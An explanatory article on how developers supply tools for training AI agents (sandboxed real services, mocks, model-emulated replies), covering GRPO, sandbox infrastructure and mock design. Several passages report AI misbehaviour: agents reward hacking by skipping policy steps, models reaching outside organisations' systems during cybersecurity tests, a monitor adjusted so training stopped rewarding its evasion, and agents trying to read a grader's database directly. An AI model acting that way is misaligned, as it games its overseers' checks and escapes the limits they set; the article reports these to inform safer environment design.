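# Real sandboxed services, mocks or model-emulated tools: choosing the tools an AI agent trains on

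## What training tools must do, and three ways to supply them

An AI agent is a language model that does tasks by calling software. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent might first look up order 4417. It does this by sending a tool call, a request with a name (look up order) and arguments (4417), and uses the reply to choose its next call. Most software accepts such requests through an application programming interface (API), a published list of the operations that other programs can use.

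Developers teach much of this skill by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. During these attempts, something has to answer the agent's tool calls. Letting a half-trained model practise on a company's live payment account would be too risky, so developers need an isolated copy of the real software, a program that imitates it, or a second language model that generates the replies. The agent learns from these replies even when they are wrong.

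A refund agent for an online shop might look up orders in the shop's own database, issue refunds through a payment company's API, and track parcels through whichever of 200 carriers is delivering them. The shop controls the database completely. It has an account and good documentation for the payment API, but it knows little about most of the carriers beyond where to send a tracking number.

### Learning from a group of attempts

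Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment-building start-ups for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They describe a task as a prompt, which sets the objective, plus a grader, which determines how far an attempt met it. The grader is typically an automatic test or a language model with a list of criteria. In one of their examples, the agent must search a copy of the Airbnb website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and the grader only has to check the final answer. For the refund agent, the prompt might be a customer's complaint and the grader a script that inspects the shop's records after the agent has finished.

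The developer runs the same task several times from the same starting state. The attempts still differ, because a language model picks its words partly at random: one attempt may check the payment record first while another issues a refund straight away. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then judges each attempt against the others in its group. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the central quantity, the advantage of attempt *i*, as

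advantage*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here r*ᵢ* is the attempt's reward, μ the group's average reward, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, within a limit on how far one update can move the model. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

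If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The formula contains only scores, so an attempt that scored well because a tool happened to return a convenient reply is reinforced as much as one that scored well through good judgement. Noise in the replies therefore carries over into the update.

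### The parts of an environment

Everything the agent acts on during training makes up its environment. In the survey's formal definition this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that the agent can influence but can see only in part. Apart from the list of permitted actions and a factor that discounts later rewards, the definition has four parts, and the refund agent has a version of each:

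- The state is everything that is currently true in the environment: which orders exist, which charges the shop has already refunded, where each parcel is.
- The transition rule gives the next state once the agent has acted. After a successful refund, the charge has less money left on it.
- The observation is what the agent gets to see, here the reply to its call. The agent never sees the tables themselves.
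- The reward is the number that the grader produces.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a retail domain similar to the refund agent's, with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the data. A language model plays the customer, and neither it nor the agent can look into the database directly. Each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same data always does the same thing. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise.

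Yao and colleagues built this to test agents, but the design works equally well for training. They acknowledge that an agent can process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1. A way to earn reward without properly doing the task is an exploit, and an agent that learns to use one is reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment.

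### Three ways to answer a tool call

A real sandboxed service is the actual software, running where the agent's actions cannot reach real users or data. A mock is a program that imitates the service by following fixed rules. With an emulated tool, a language model, called the emulator, reads the call and writes a reply without any program implementing the tool.

The same division appears across the research literature. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, the paper behind the AgentScaler models, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) sort tool environments into real-world ones, ones that a language model simulates, and simulated ones "based on a state config", meaning programs that operate on stored data. They write that real tools give the most authentic feedback, but calling them constantly is slow and expensive, and keeping the services stable is difficult. Model-written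 replies are plausible but prone to hallucination, and they vary from one call to the next. Offline programs are cheap and respond quickly, but building a reliable set of tools takes manual work, and it is difficult to check the set's quality without people.

This classification needs one adjustment, because its first class consists of actual tools on live services, and a sandboxed copy avoids some of the objections to those. *ParaAgent* (2026), for instance, rejects live APIs for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risk, but a copy filled with invented customers removes most of the privacy risk.

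In their own method, Fang and colleagues treat every tool call as either a read from a database or a write to one. They collected more than 30,000 APIs, grouped them into over 1,000 domains, generated a database structure for each domain, and turned the tools into Python code that reads and writes it. This simplification fits the shop's order tools almost exactly. It fits the carriers less well, since a parcel moves whether or not anyone calls the tracking tool, and a mock also needs a rule for that movement. The AgentScaler models learned by imitating successful recorded attempts. Fang and colleagues say their environments are also well suited to reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

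A model-driven pipeline produces the programs in AgentScaler. An environment whose code a language model generated in advance is still a mock, because the program alone determines what happens once training starts. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, separating generated code with its own database from environments in which a language model imitates the tools live. Its automated pipeline produced 85 environments with 842 tools, which weakens the objection about manual work. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) also lists three code-generating systems separately from simulators that answer with a language model. The survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes more generally between "symbolic" environments, where executing code produces the next state, and "neural" ones, where a network predicts it.

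A model that misunderstands the payment API may make the same initial error whether it writes the tool's code or emulates its replies live. In code, the error sits in one place, recurs on every call that reaches it, and disappears for good once corrected, while an emulator may handle the same call correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

The vocabulary is less settled than the division, and two of the words change sides from paper to paper:

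| Source | Actual software | Program with fixed rules | Model writes each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | real-world | simulated, based on a state config | LLM-simulated |
| Xu and colleagues | production | synthetic | simulated |
| *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* | | | mock |

The last row comes from *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), whose "mock environment" consists entirely of language models simulating the tools and the user. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what produces the tool replies rather than relying on the label.

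### One refund call, three replies

A customer writes that her refund never arrived, but the shop refunded the whole charge last week. The agent should tell her so and not issue another refund. In some attempts, it will call the refund tool without checking whether the charge was already refunded.

Stripe's *Create a refund*, part of the payment company's API reference, says that the real service returns an error when a call tries to refund a charge that has already been fully refunded. Stripe's *Error codes* lists this error as `charge_already_refunded` and advises inspecting the existing refunds to confirm whether the intended one is complete. An agent that receives the error can still recover by looking up the earlier refund and telling the customer about it.

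A careless mock of a refund service reports success for a second refund request because its author copied the normal reply from the documentation, with a refund identifier, an amount and the status "succeeded", and never wrote a rule for a second request. Every field has the right name and type, so the mock would pass a check of its formats and still misstate how much money was refunded. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which describes mocks of the office tools Jira and Confluence, lists matching the public request and reply formats as a design goal and calls this schema fidelity. It also requires that a created item show up in later look-ups.

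Suppose six of eight attempts issue the second refund and two check first and decline. If the grader only looks for a refund with the status "succeeded", the six earn 1 and the two earn 0. The formula then gives the two careful attempts an advantage of −1.73, and the update makes the model less likely to check. A grader in the style of τ-bench, which compares the final records with the correct ones, would catch the duplicate as long as the mock recorded it.

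An emulator's answer is harder to predict. It may return the proper error, or it may return a well-formed success with a new identifier, even though three calls earlier it reported that the same charge had no money left on it. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) shows how such replies arise. When an agent requested a customer's details, the emulator had no record of that customer's profile, reasoned that it could fill the remaining fields with plausible data, and returned an email address, a street address and a date of birth. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, the emulator had no database and worked from tool descriptions, the expected reply format, one sample attempt and the history so far. OpenAI's o4-mini both emulated the tools and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

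An emulator that has the records can be better at refusing calls that ought to fail. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the exact current data and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes to the data. On the 20 such calls, all seven correctly left the data alone. The models had trouble with calls that should make several changes at once. For four of them, when an update involving three or more changes went wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50–64% of cases. The agent then sees a correct confirmation while the records are wrong, and a later call or the grader uses those records.

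### Five criteria

Developers ultimately want transfer, meaning that what the agent learns in training works on the real service. Measuring transfer is slow and possible only after training, so developers compare the options on five properties they can examine beforehand.

- Fidelity is how closely the replies and side effects match those of the real service, including its errors. More of it usually means running more of the real software or writing more rules, and both raise the price and slow the attempts down.
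- Cost is the money and labour needed to build, run and maintain the tools. The option that needs the least building, an emulator with a good prompt, moves the expense to every single call and gives up repeatable replies as well.
- Scale is partly throughput, the number of attempts that an environment can serve per hour, and partly breadth, the number of different tools it can cover. Breadth comes most easily from a model that invents replies (the emulator in *ParaAgent* draws on a library of 50,011 tool interfaces), and nobody can check fidelity by hand on that many.
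- Determinism means that the same starting state and the same calls always give the same replies. Real services have clocks, outages and other users, so making replies perfectly repeatable removes some of what the agent will meet after training.
- Exploitability is how easily the agent can earn reward without doing the task. Any departure from the real service's behaviour may open an exploit, and determinism cuts both ways here, because a fixed flaw is easy to reproduce and repair but pays out every time until somebody does.

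For the refund agent, these properties conflict within a single task. A task about a lost parcel needs both the payment tool and the parcel-tracking tool in the same attempt. A false success from the payment tool can cost money after release, which is a reason to make that tool high-fidelity. For parcel tracking, the first problem is breadth, because there are 200 carriers.

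## Running the real service in a sandbox

The refund agent depends on software that the shop can isolate to different degrees. The shop can install its own order system on any machine and run as many private copies as it has room for. The payment company runs its API only on its own servers, but it offers a test mode in which invented cards produce charges and refunds without moving money. For most of the carriers, the shop has only an ordinary account on the live tracking service.

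In each case real software answers the calls, but the developer's control over it differs. With a local copy, the developer sets the starting data and can discard the copy after each attempt. In a good test mode, the vendor's own rules produce the replies, including the error for refunding a charge twice, but the vendor decides how many calls to accept and when to change the behaviour. Some test modes only return canned replies for a few sample inputs, which makes them mocks hosted by the vendor. A test account on a live service gives the most authentic replies but the least control, because the agent's calls take effect among real users' data and the developer usually cannot undo them.

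### From an image to a fresh copy

Developers usually run a local copy of the service in a container. They package the program with its libraries and files into an image, then run the image as a container, isolated from other programs on the machine. Most published detail on doing this for training is about coding agents, whose tools are a command line and a folder of code, but the same steps work for an order system.

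**Building the image.** *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform that DeepSeek uses to train its models. In one week its containers drew on 11,266 base images, which hold the operating system and common software, and 102,171 workspaces, which hold the files for particular tasks. Many sandboxes also needed a toolkit, such as the program that runs the agent. The platform stores these parts as separate layers and stacks them when a sandbox starts, so a toolkit update doesn't require rebuilding every image that uses the toolkit. The shop could do the same with one layer for the database server, one for the order software and a small one for each task's data.

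DeepSeek has agents do much of the work of building environments. An agent works in a sandbox until the software runs, and the platform saves the disk changes as a new environment. The agents that build and the agents that train use separate accounts, and the platform deletes leftover build data before saving, because a reference answer could otherwise end up in the saved environment.

**Loading the starting data.** For the refund task, the starting data is invented customers, order 4417 and last week's refund. This is also the time to check the grader. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service that Amazon built for its own training runs. Before training, the service checks under the run's exact settings that a known correct solution passes and an empty one fails. This check removed two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing problems, because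 an empty solution passed.

The refund task would fail the same check if its grader compared only the database records. The shop has already refunded the charge, so the correct final records are the same as the starting records, and an agent that does nothing would pass. The grader also has to confirm that the agent told the customer about the earlier refund.

**Taking a snapshot.** Once the software is running with its data loaded, the developer saves that state so that later copies can skip the boot. A disk snapshot saves only the files, while a fuller one also saves the memory of the running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps a frozen process in memory as a template and starts new copies from it. It can also return an attempt to an earlier point within milliseconds, which helps training methods that branch from the middle of an attempt. It saves the state while the agent waits for the language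 model's next output, so saving adds little visible delay. If the template is no longer in memory, DeltaBox has to restore the copy from saved data, which is slower.

**Starting one copy per attempt.** *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, runs every attempt in a fresh sandbox. Amazon's coding runs use two sandboxes per attempt. The agent works in the first, then the trainer applies the agent's changes in a clean second sandbox and runs the tests there, so a program the agent left running cannot affect the score. The refund agent's developer could get the same protection by exporting the order tables at the end of the attempt and grading them elsewhere.

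**Restricting the network.** The order system may email customers or contact the payment company on its own. DeepSeek's platform attaches a list of permitted destinations to each sandbox and can change the list between stages of a task. Amazon's coding setup blocks all outgoing connections except replies to the trainer. In a live check, Yan and colleagues found that six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could still reach it, because only a patched version of the software installed the block. The service now allows the label only if it has also installed the rule. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes, which would have let it change a reward. Each sandbox now requires its own access token and accepts connections only from the trainer and the machine it runs on. Together, the rules for outgoing and incoming traffic raised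 the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

Isolation can also change how the software behaves. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified under several conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, 11 of those when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. If a tool depends on an outside server and no one has noticed, its failure in such a sandbox will look like the agent's mistake.

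**Resetting.** The safest reset is to delete the copy and start another from the snapshot. Cleaning a used copy avoids starting a new one but is easy to get wrong. For code, the standard commands that restore a project's files do not restore installed packages, background processes or the time zone. Amazon's service therefore records all three when it creates a grading sandbox and compares them after each use. It replaces the sandbox if it cannot restore them, and after eight uses in any case. A fresh copy was needed after the check in only 8 of 64,199 cases on SWE-bench Verified, but in 23.7% of cases on SWE-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, often because the tests had rebuilt files. An order system also stores data outside its orders table, so emptying that table does not, for example, reset the counter that assigns the next order number or clear the queue of unsent emails.

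### Thousands of copies at once

DeepSeek runs its sandboxes in units of about 160 machines. One unit serves around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with peaks of about 380,000 at once and more than 5,000 new ones per second. Yan and colleagues report smaller figures for Amazon's service but describe the conditions in more detail. The service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. A later scale-up reached 11,858 sandboxes at once, each with only 128 MiB of memory.

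Demand for sandboxes comes in bursts. A single DeepSeek job may request 32,000 sandboxes, and when two Amazon runs started together, creation requests reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8. Amazon's service spaces out its requests because every new sandbox goes through the same scheduling and network software. In a test of 10,000 simultaneous requests, half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all were usable after 308.

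**Memory** usually runs out before processing power. A sandbox spends most of its life waiting for the language model to produce the next action (74–91% in two of Amazon's campaigns). While it waits, it uses almost no processing power but still has to keep its files and programs. If each sandbox reserves 2 processor cores and 8 GiB of memory, one of Amazon's machine types has enough cores for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21.

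Most of that reserved memory goes unused. A sample of 198 of Amazon's sandboxes used 1.9% of it on average. DeepSeek therefore promises its sandboxes more memory in total than the machines contain. Its unit has about 250 TB, or roughly 0.66 GB per sandbox at the peak. This only works if few sandboxes need their full allowance at the same moment. The saving may be smaller for an order system, because its database and web server occupy memory even when no call arrives.

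DeepSeek can also pause sandboxes when a training job loses its GPUs to another job. The platform saves each sandbox's memory to disk and resumes the sandbox at the next call. Nobody can pause an outside service this way, so if an attempt resumes hours later, its login may have expired or a record may have changed.

The strength of the isolation also affects how many copies a machine can run. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault in the kernel can expose or crash all of them. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs per machine. Amazon's team kept containers, partly because microVMs need special support from the underlying machines, and does not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. The isolation layer can also reduce fidelity.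 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a program and the machine, then moving some sandboxes to microVMs because they behave more like ordinary Linux.

**Start-up time** depends mostly on whether the machine already has the image. In one set of Amazon's recorded runs with images of 1.3–8.4 GB, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it did not. DeepSeek avoids the full download by fetching data only when the software reads it, because the software used just 4.2% to 13.3% of the data in the images DeepSeek sampled. In a test that launched 8,192 containers on ten machines, all the work took about 35 minutes this way and more than an hour when the machines downloaded complete images first.

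Faster starts do not necessarily speed up training, however. In Amazon's traces, waiting for the agent's sandbox took at most 0.9% of the time of a training step, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5–6.8%. Preparing grading sandboxes in advance cut the median wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times its previous level, and three pairs of runs did not establish a lasting speed-up. In these runs, the model kept learning from finished attempts while others continued, which hides delays that would slow a trainer that waits for every attempt. LEGO-RL's developers likewise found that setting up sandboxes takes little time on average, with occasional long delays.

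**Image storage** becomes a problem when every task has its own image. The images and workspaces that DeepSeek used in one week came to more than 130 TB, and the median container image served only three sandboxes within a job, so keeping recent images on each machine helped little. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) drops full container images and reduces the stored environments from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for one set of coding tasks and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified. Barber and Denain note that a copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly contains only one. The refund agent hardly has this problem, because all of the shop's tasks could share one image and differ only in a few megabytes of order data.

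### What rules a real service out

The most common obstacle is that only the vendor can run the software. The shop cannot install the payment company's refund system or a carrier's tracking system, so its options are the test mode and the live account, both subject to the vendor's limits.

Rate limits are the easiest of these to calculate. If 64 tasks with eight attempts each make ten payment calls per attempt, the service receives 5,120 calls. At a limit of 30 calls per second, these take almost three minutes even if they are evenly spaced. Creating the starting data adds more calls, because every attempt at an ordinary refund needs a new charge.

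Yan and colleagues ran into such limits with their own company's product, a hosted service from Amazon's cloud business where they first ran their sandboxes. By default, it allowed 30 calls per second of each kind and 1,000 simultaneous sessions. The team obtained higher limits for starting sessions and running commands, but when two kinds of training job closed their sessions together, requests to stop sessions reached about 117 per second, including retries, and attempts timed out. One later campaign needed up to 1,728 attempts in progress at once. The team moved to sandboxes on its own cluster, which also let it choose its own images.

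Logins are another problem, because a live site may ask for a code sent to a phone or for proof that the visitor is human. A developer can log in beforehand and give the agent an open session, but sessions expire, and hundreds of attempts that share one account will interfere with each other. If the agent refunds a charge in one attempt, the charge will already be refunded in the next, and the task will no longer match what the grader expects. Separate accounts prevent this interference if the vendor allows enough of them.

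A service's terms of use may forbid training an agent on it. Many services prohibit automated access or bulk traffic, and a vendor that welcomes an agent acting for a paying customer may still object to hundreds of thousands of practice calls. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its own site. They also describe partnerships between AI labs and software makers, such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. They think it likely that these companies often help build environments or tasks, though they do not know the details. If a service refuses access, a developer without such a partnership usually has to build a copy of the site.

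Even a willing vendor will keep changing its product. Over a training run, which can last days or weeks, a button may move, a field may get a new name or an old version of the API may shut down. The data changes too. Finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing has a fixed answer on a frozen copy of Airbnb, but on the live site someone may book that listing between two attempts in the same group, and the grader would then mark a correct answer wrong.

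### When actions reach outsiders

An agent makes many mistakes in training, and on a live service those mistakes may affect real people. It may send a message to a stranger or reserve a room that another guest wanted. A local copy carries the same risk if it contains real customer records and a working connection to the mail server. The copy should therefore use invented customers, and it should also block outgoing mail because an invented address may belong to someone.

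In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three affected organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later reported a fourth Anthropic case, from January, that went unnoticed until August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, and that OpenAI published a report with plans for tighter security.

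Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules the company now applies to its cybersecurity tests, and several of them also suit ordinary tool training. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation, because in the July cases Anthropic had told its models they were offline when they were not. The prompt states what is off-limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment. A monitor follows each run and can end it. In training, Anthropic had to modify its monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

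Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another way when their target is offline. If the refund tool stops responding, for example, the agent may try whatever else it can reach. An unreliable service can therefore be a safety problem as well as a source of bad rewards.

### Signs that a real service is failing

**Timeouts scored as failures.** Suppose four of eight refund attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.5, and each correct attempt gets a normalized advantage of +1. If the payment service times out on two of the correct attempts and the grader gives them 0, the average falls to 0.25 and those two get −0.58. Training then makes the model less likely to repeat the correct actions it took in them.

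Attempts with more calls are also more likely to fail from timeouts. If each call has a 1% chance of a fatal timeout, an attempt with five calls fails this way about 5% of the time and one with twenty calls about 18% of the time. An agent that checks the payment record before acting makes more calls, so it times out more often and learns to check less.

Amazon's trainer separates infrastructure faults from the agent's failures. It retries when it recognises an infrastructure fault, replaces the attempt if the retries produce no verdict, and gives zero only when the tests fail or the agent's changes cannot be applied. This method depends on accurate error reports, and an earlier version of Amazon's software could report a failed command as a success when the reply arrived in pieces. Yan and colleagues could not establish how often that happened. A developer can at least count how many attempts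 at each task end without a verdict. In one of Amazon's checks, a 120-second limit on start-up left nine of 280 tasks without a verdict, and scoring those as zeros would have made the tasks look impossibly hard.

The clearest sign of leftover data is a known correct solution that passed yesterday but fails today, or a first look-up that returns a refund the agent has not made. Amazon's service stops reusing a grading sandbox when its verdict contradicts an earlier one. Whole sandboxes can also be left over. A training program may give up on a request just before the sandbox starts, and then nothing is responsible for deleting it. In one stress test, before the team fixed this, there were at least 4,181 more running sandboxes than agents to use them. When a service is used through test accounts, half-finished orders can accumulate instead, so the developer should compare the number of records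 at the start of each day with the number that the setup script creates.

**Success rates that drift with the time of day.** The model changes during training, so a dip in its success rate could have many causes. If a fixed script makes the same correct calls every hour, only the service or the machines around it can change the script's results. Conditions can shift within hours even on a company's own cluster. During one 2.2-hour window, 19–25% of Amazon's new sandboxes in each step of a test failed at their first attempt to get a network address, and the slowest 1% took as long as 102 seconds to become ready. In one campaign, 12 of 39 runs met faults in the system that admits new sandboxes, while the other 27 obtained a sandbox on 99.7% of their starts. With a live payment or tracking service, results can also vary with other customers' traffic, which the developer cannot see. If the script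 fails more often every weekday afternoon, the rewards from those hours partly reflect the vendor's traffic, and the developer should discard those attempts before updating the model.

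## Writing or generating a mock of the service

The payment company's test mode applies the company's own refund rules, but it limits calls per second, and the shop cannot reset it between attempts. A mock runs on the shop's own machines, so the shop can start a thousand copies and reset each one by replacing a database file. But the shop has to write the refund rules itself, and the agent will learn from any errors or omissions in them.

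### Endpoints and tables

A payment company's API has far more endpoints (operations such as creating a refund) than a refund agent will use, so the developer lists the calls that the training tasks require. The refund agent needs at least four: look up a charge, list the refunds on a charge, create a refund, and look up a single refund. If the developer copied only the calls used in a quick, successful refund, the mock would have no call for listing refunds, and the agent could not practise checking a charge's refunds when a customer reports one missing.

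Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, built mocks of five office services (Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack) to test agents without endangering real accounts. The mocks covered all 38 Calendar methods but only 45 of Slack's 83. If a developer trained an agent on the Slack mock, calls to the missing methods would always fail, and the agent would learn to avoid methods that work on the real Slack.

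The payment mock's database needs three tables, for customers, charges and refunds, with each refund pointing to its charge. It is safer to calculate the amount left on a charge each time a call needs it than to store it, because the code would have to update a stored amount everywhere it adds a refund. For example, if a customer paid $80 and the shop has refunded $30, the mock would add up the refunds, subtract them from the charge and return $50. Li and colleagues list storing a fixed value where the real service computes one as a recurring type of bug in their office mocks.

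### Rules and error codes

When a refund request arrives, the mock goes through a few conditions in order and acts on the first that applies.

| Condition | Reply | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| No charge has this identifier | Error: unknown charge | None |
| The charge has no money left | Error: `charge_already_refunded` | None |
| The request exceeds the amount left | Error: amount too large | None |
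| None of the above | A new refund with an identifier, amount and status | One new row in the refunds table |

For the $80 charge, a request for $60 stops at the third row. A request for $50 succeeds, but a repeat stops at the second row. If the mock compared the amounts first, the repeat would return the error for an excessive amount, and the agent would not get the hint that an earlier refund exists.

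A developer can take some of these rules from the documentation, but documentation often omits constraints and the details of error handling. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find the rest. It simulates personal applications such as Slack and Instagram, whose tools agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. The team opened test accounts on the real services and wrote a valid call for each tool by hand. A model then distorted these calls by using the wrong type of value, leaving out a required field, exceeding a numerical limit, or combining contradictory arguments. The team sent the distorted calls to the live services and recorded the replies. A second model separated proper error messages from unexplained failures, so that the mocks would not copy an outage as if it were a rule. Finally, a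 model wrote a Python program for each tool from the recordings.

Wang and colleagues report that this method predicts the real services' behaviour very accurately with little manual work. For the payment service, however, none of the four distortions would trigger the most important error, because a second refund request can fail even when it is identical to the first, which succeeded. The developer therefore has to record sequences of calls as well as single ones. The payment company's test mode is well suited to this, because its rate limits easily allow a few hundred recorded calls, though not training.

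Recordings of the real service are also useful for testing a mock once it exists. For *ClawsBench*, Li and colleagues collected 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts and wrote 328 automated tests that compare the structure of the mocks' replies with that of the real ones. They found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug. Most often, a mock returned a complete record after a change, when the real service returns only a few fields. Other types included returning empty fields that the real service omits, and giving as much detail for each item in a list as for a look-up of a single item.

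Even small differences like these can change what the agent learns. If the mock's list of charges also showed the refunds on each one, the agent would learn to skip the separate call for refunds. On a real service whose list omits refunds, it would then conclude that no refund exists.

These tests also have gaps. The Gmail mock has 62 endpoints but only 33 recorded pairs, so at least 29 endpoints had no real reply to compare against. The developers also kept two known differences because these simplified the mocks or affected no grader.

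### Starting data, reset and inspection

The starting data has to include the records the agent needs and others it could plausibly act on by mistake. *ClawsBench* mixes the records relevant to a task with irrelevant ones. In the payment mock, one customer might have two $80 charges from the same day, only one of which has been refunded. If every customer had a single charge, the agent would never need to find out which purchase the customer means.

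In *MCP-Persona*, a model picks one of four ways to fill each data field. It can draw from a fixed list, write free text, call a small random generator that follows a required format, or use real text from public posts after masking personal details. Another step then links the records, for example by adding existing users to a chat. For the payment mock, a refund's status would come from a fixed list, a charge's identifier from a random generator, and the customer's complaint from a model or from the shop's old emails with the names removed.

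The grader then needs to read the data in a way that the agent cannot. The ClawsBench mocks save the database before each task, and the grader compares it with the database afterwards. Some of the tested agents, which had a command line, found the address of a service and tried to open its database file with a database program and then with Python. They went back to the normal API when the file permissions stopped them. Li and colleagues found no successful attempt in 7,224 runs. A payment mock should likewise keep its database where the agent's account cannot read it.

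During training, many attempts have to use the mock at once. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 mock web applications that give each attempt its own session. Every change and reset affects only that session, so hundreds of attempts can share one running program. The developer can also load any starting state without changing the code, so the same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next. Giving each attempt its own copy of the program and database is simpler, and for a small payment mock it takes few computing resources.

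### A pipeline that writes the whole mock

A language model can do every step above. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model (AWM), a pipeline that started from the names of 100 popular websites and produced 1,000 mock services with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. The list of services includes a Stripe Dashboard and several invented payment companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the writing, in seven stages:

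1. *Scenarios.* The model expands the 100 names into 1,000 descriptions of websites and applications. A filter keeps those where users mainly create, read, change and delete records, and removes near-duplicates. News sites and search engines drop out because a model cannot convincingly invent their content.
2. *Tasks.* The model writes ten tasks for each scenario, all for a user who has already logged in.
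3. *Database.* It works out which tables the ten tasks require and defines them. The average service has 18.5 tables.
4. *Sample data.* It fills the tables so that every task is possible, with an average of 129 records.
5. *Tool specification.* It lists the name, arguments and reply format of each tool, 35 on average. In early trials, when the model wrote the code without this step, the tools often did not fit together.
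6. *Code.* It writes a Python program of about 2,000 lines that implements the tools.
7. *Checks.* For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, GPT-5 reads the function's output together with the record of the attempt and decides the score.

When a component fails to run, a model summarises the error message and the generator tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of the components ran on the first attempt. The database stages allow up to 10% of the tables or data entries to be faulty, but the finished program has to start and list its tools. No stage calls the tools to check whether their replies make sense, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs deal with crashes but do not catch logic errors.

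Their instructions for the code stage matter more for the refund agent. To get programs that run, the instructions forbid the model to write error handling, validation beyond argument types, or the usual command for returning an error. The first three rows of the refund table consist of these things. A payment mock written to these instructions has no normal way to return `charge_already_refunded`, and it would probably accept the second refund.

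Each stage reads its input from one file and writes its output to another. Snowflake, which co-developed the pipeline, publishes a command for each stage in its *Agent World Model (AWM)* (2026), so a developer can stop between stages and correct the result. The shop could accept the model's database design, add its own table of refund conditions to the tool specification, and change the instructions for the code before continuing.

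### What the price and the defect counts cover

Wang and colleagues give the cost of generation as $57.09 "per 100 samples" but do not define a sample. The most natural reading is that a sample is a service, so each service costs about 57 cents and all 1,000 cost about $570. That reading is doubtful for the last stage, because the pipeline writes a separate check for every task and each service has ten tasks. If the $2.21 listed for that stage covers 100 checks, it pays for only ten services. Checks for 100 services would then cost $22.10, raising the total for those services to about $77.

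On either reading, each service costs less than a dollar in GPT-5 fees. The tool specification is the most expensive stage at $23.74, nearly twice as much as the code. The total excludes human work, because people contributed little beyond the 100 names. It also excludes running the services and scoring attempts during training.

Two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed 100 of the services. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them, with an average of 4.13 bugs per service, and Claude found bugs in 83%, with an average of 2.70. The team inspected the bugs by hand and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as missing values, and 14% to operations that broke the database's constraints. Both kinds of bug are to be expected in code with no validation.

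Most of these bugs affect only a few tools. According to the same reviews, they make between 11.5% and 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. *EnvScaler*, a different set, of 191 generated services with about a third as much code in each, had fewer bugs per service, but around half of its tasks were impossible to complete. The number of bugs in a service is therefore a poor measure of how usable it is.

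A blocked task mostly wastes computing time, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score 0. It can also be mistaken for a hard task. Depending on the size of the model, 24% to 28% of the tasks went unsolved throughout training, and Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If the reviewers' estimate holds for the training tasks, roughly half of the unsolved ones may have been impossible.

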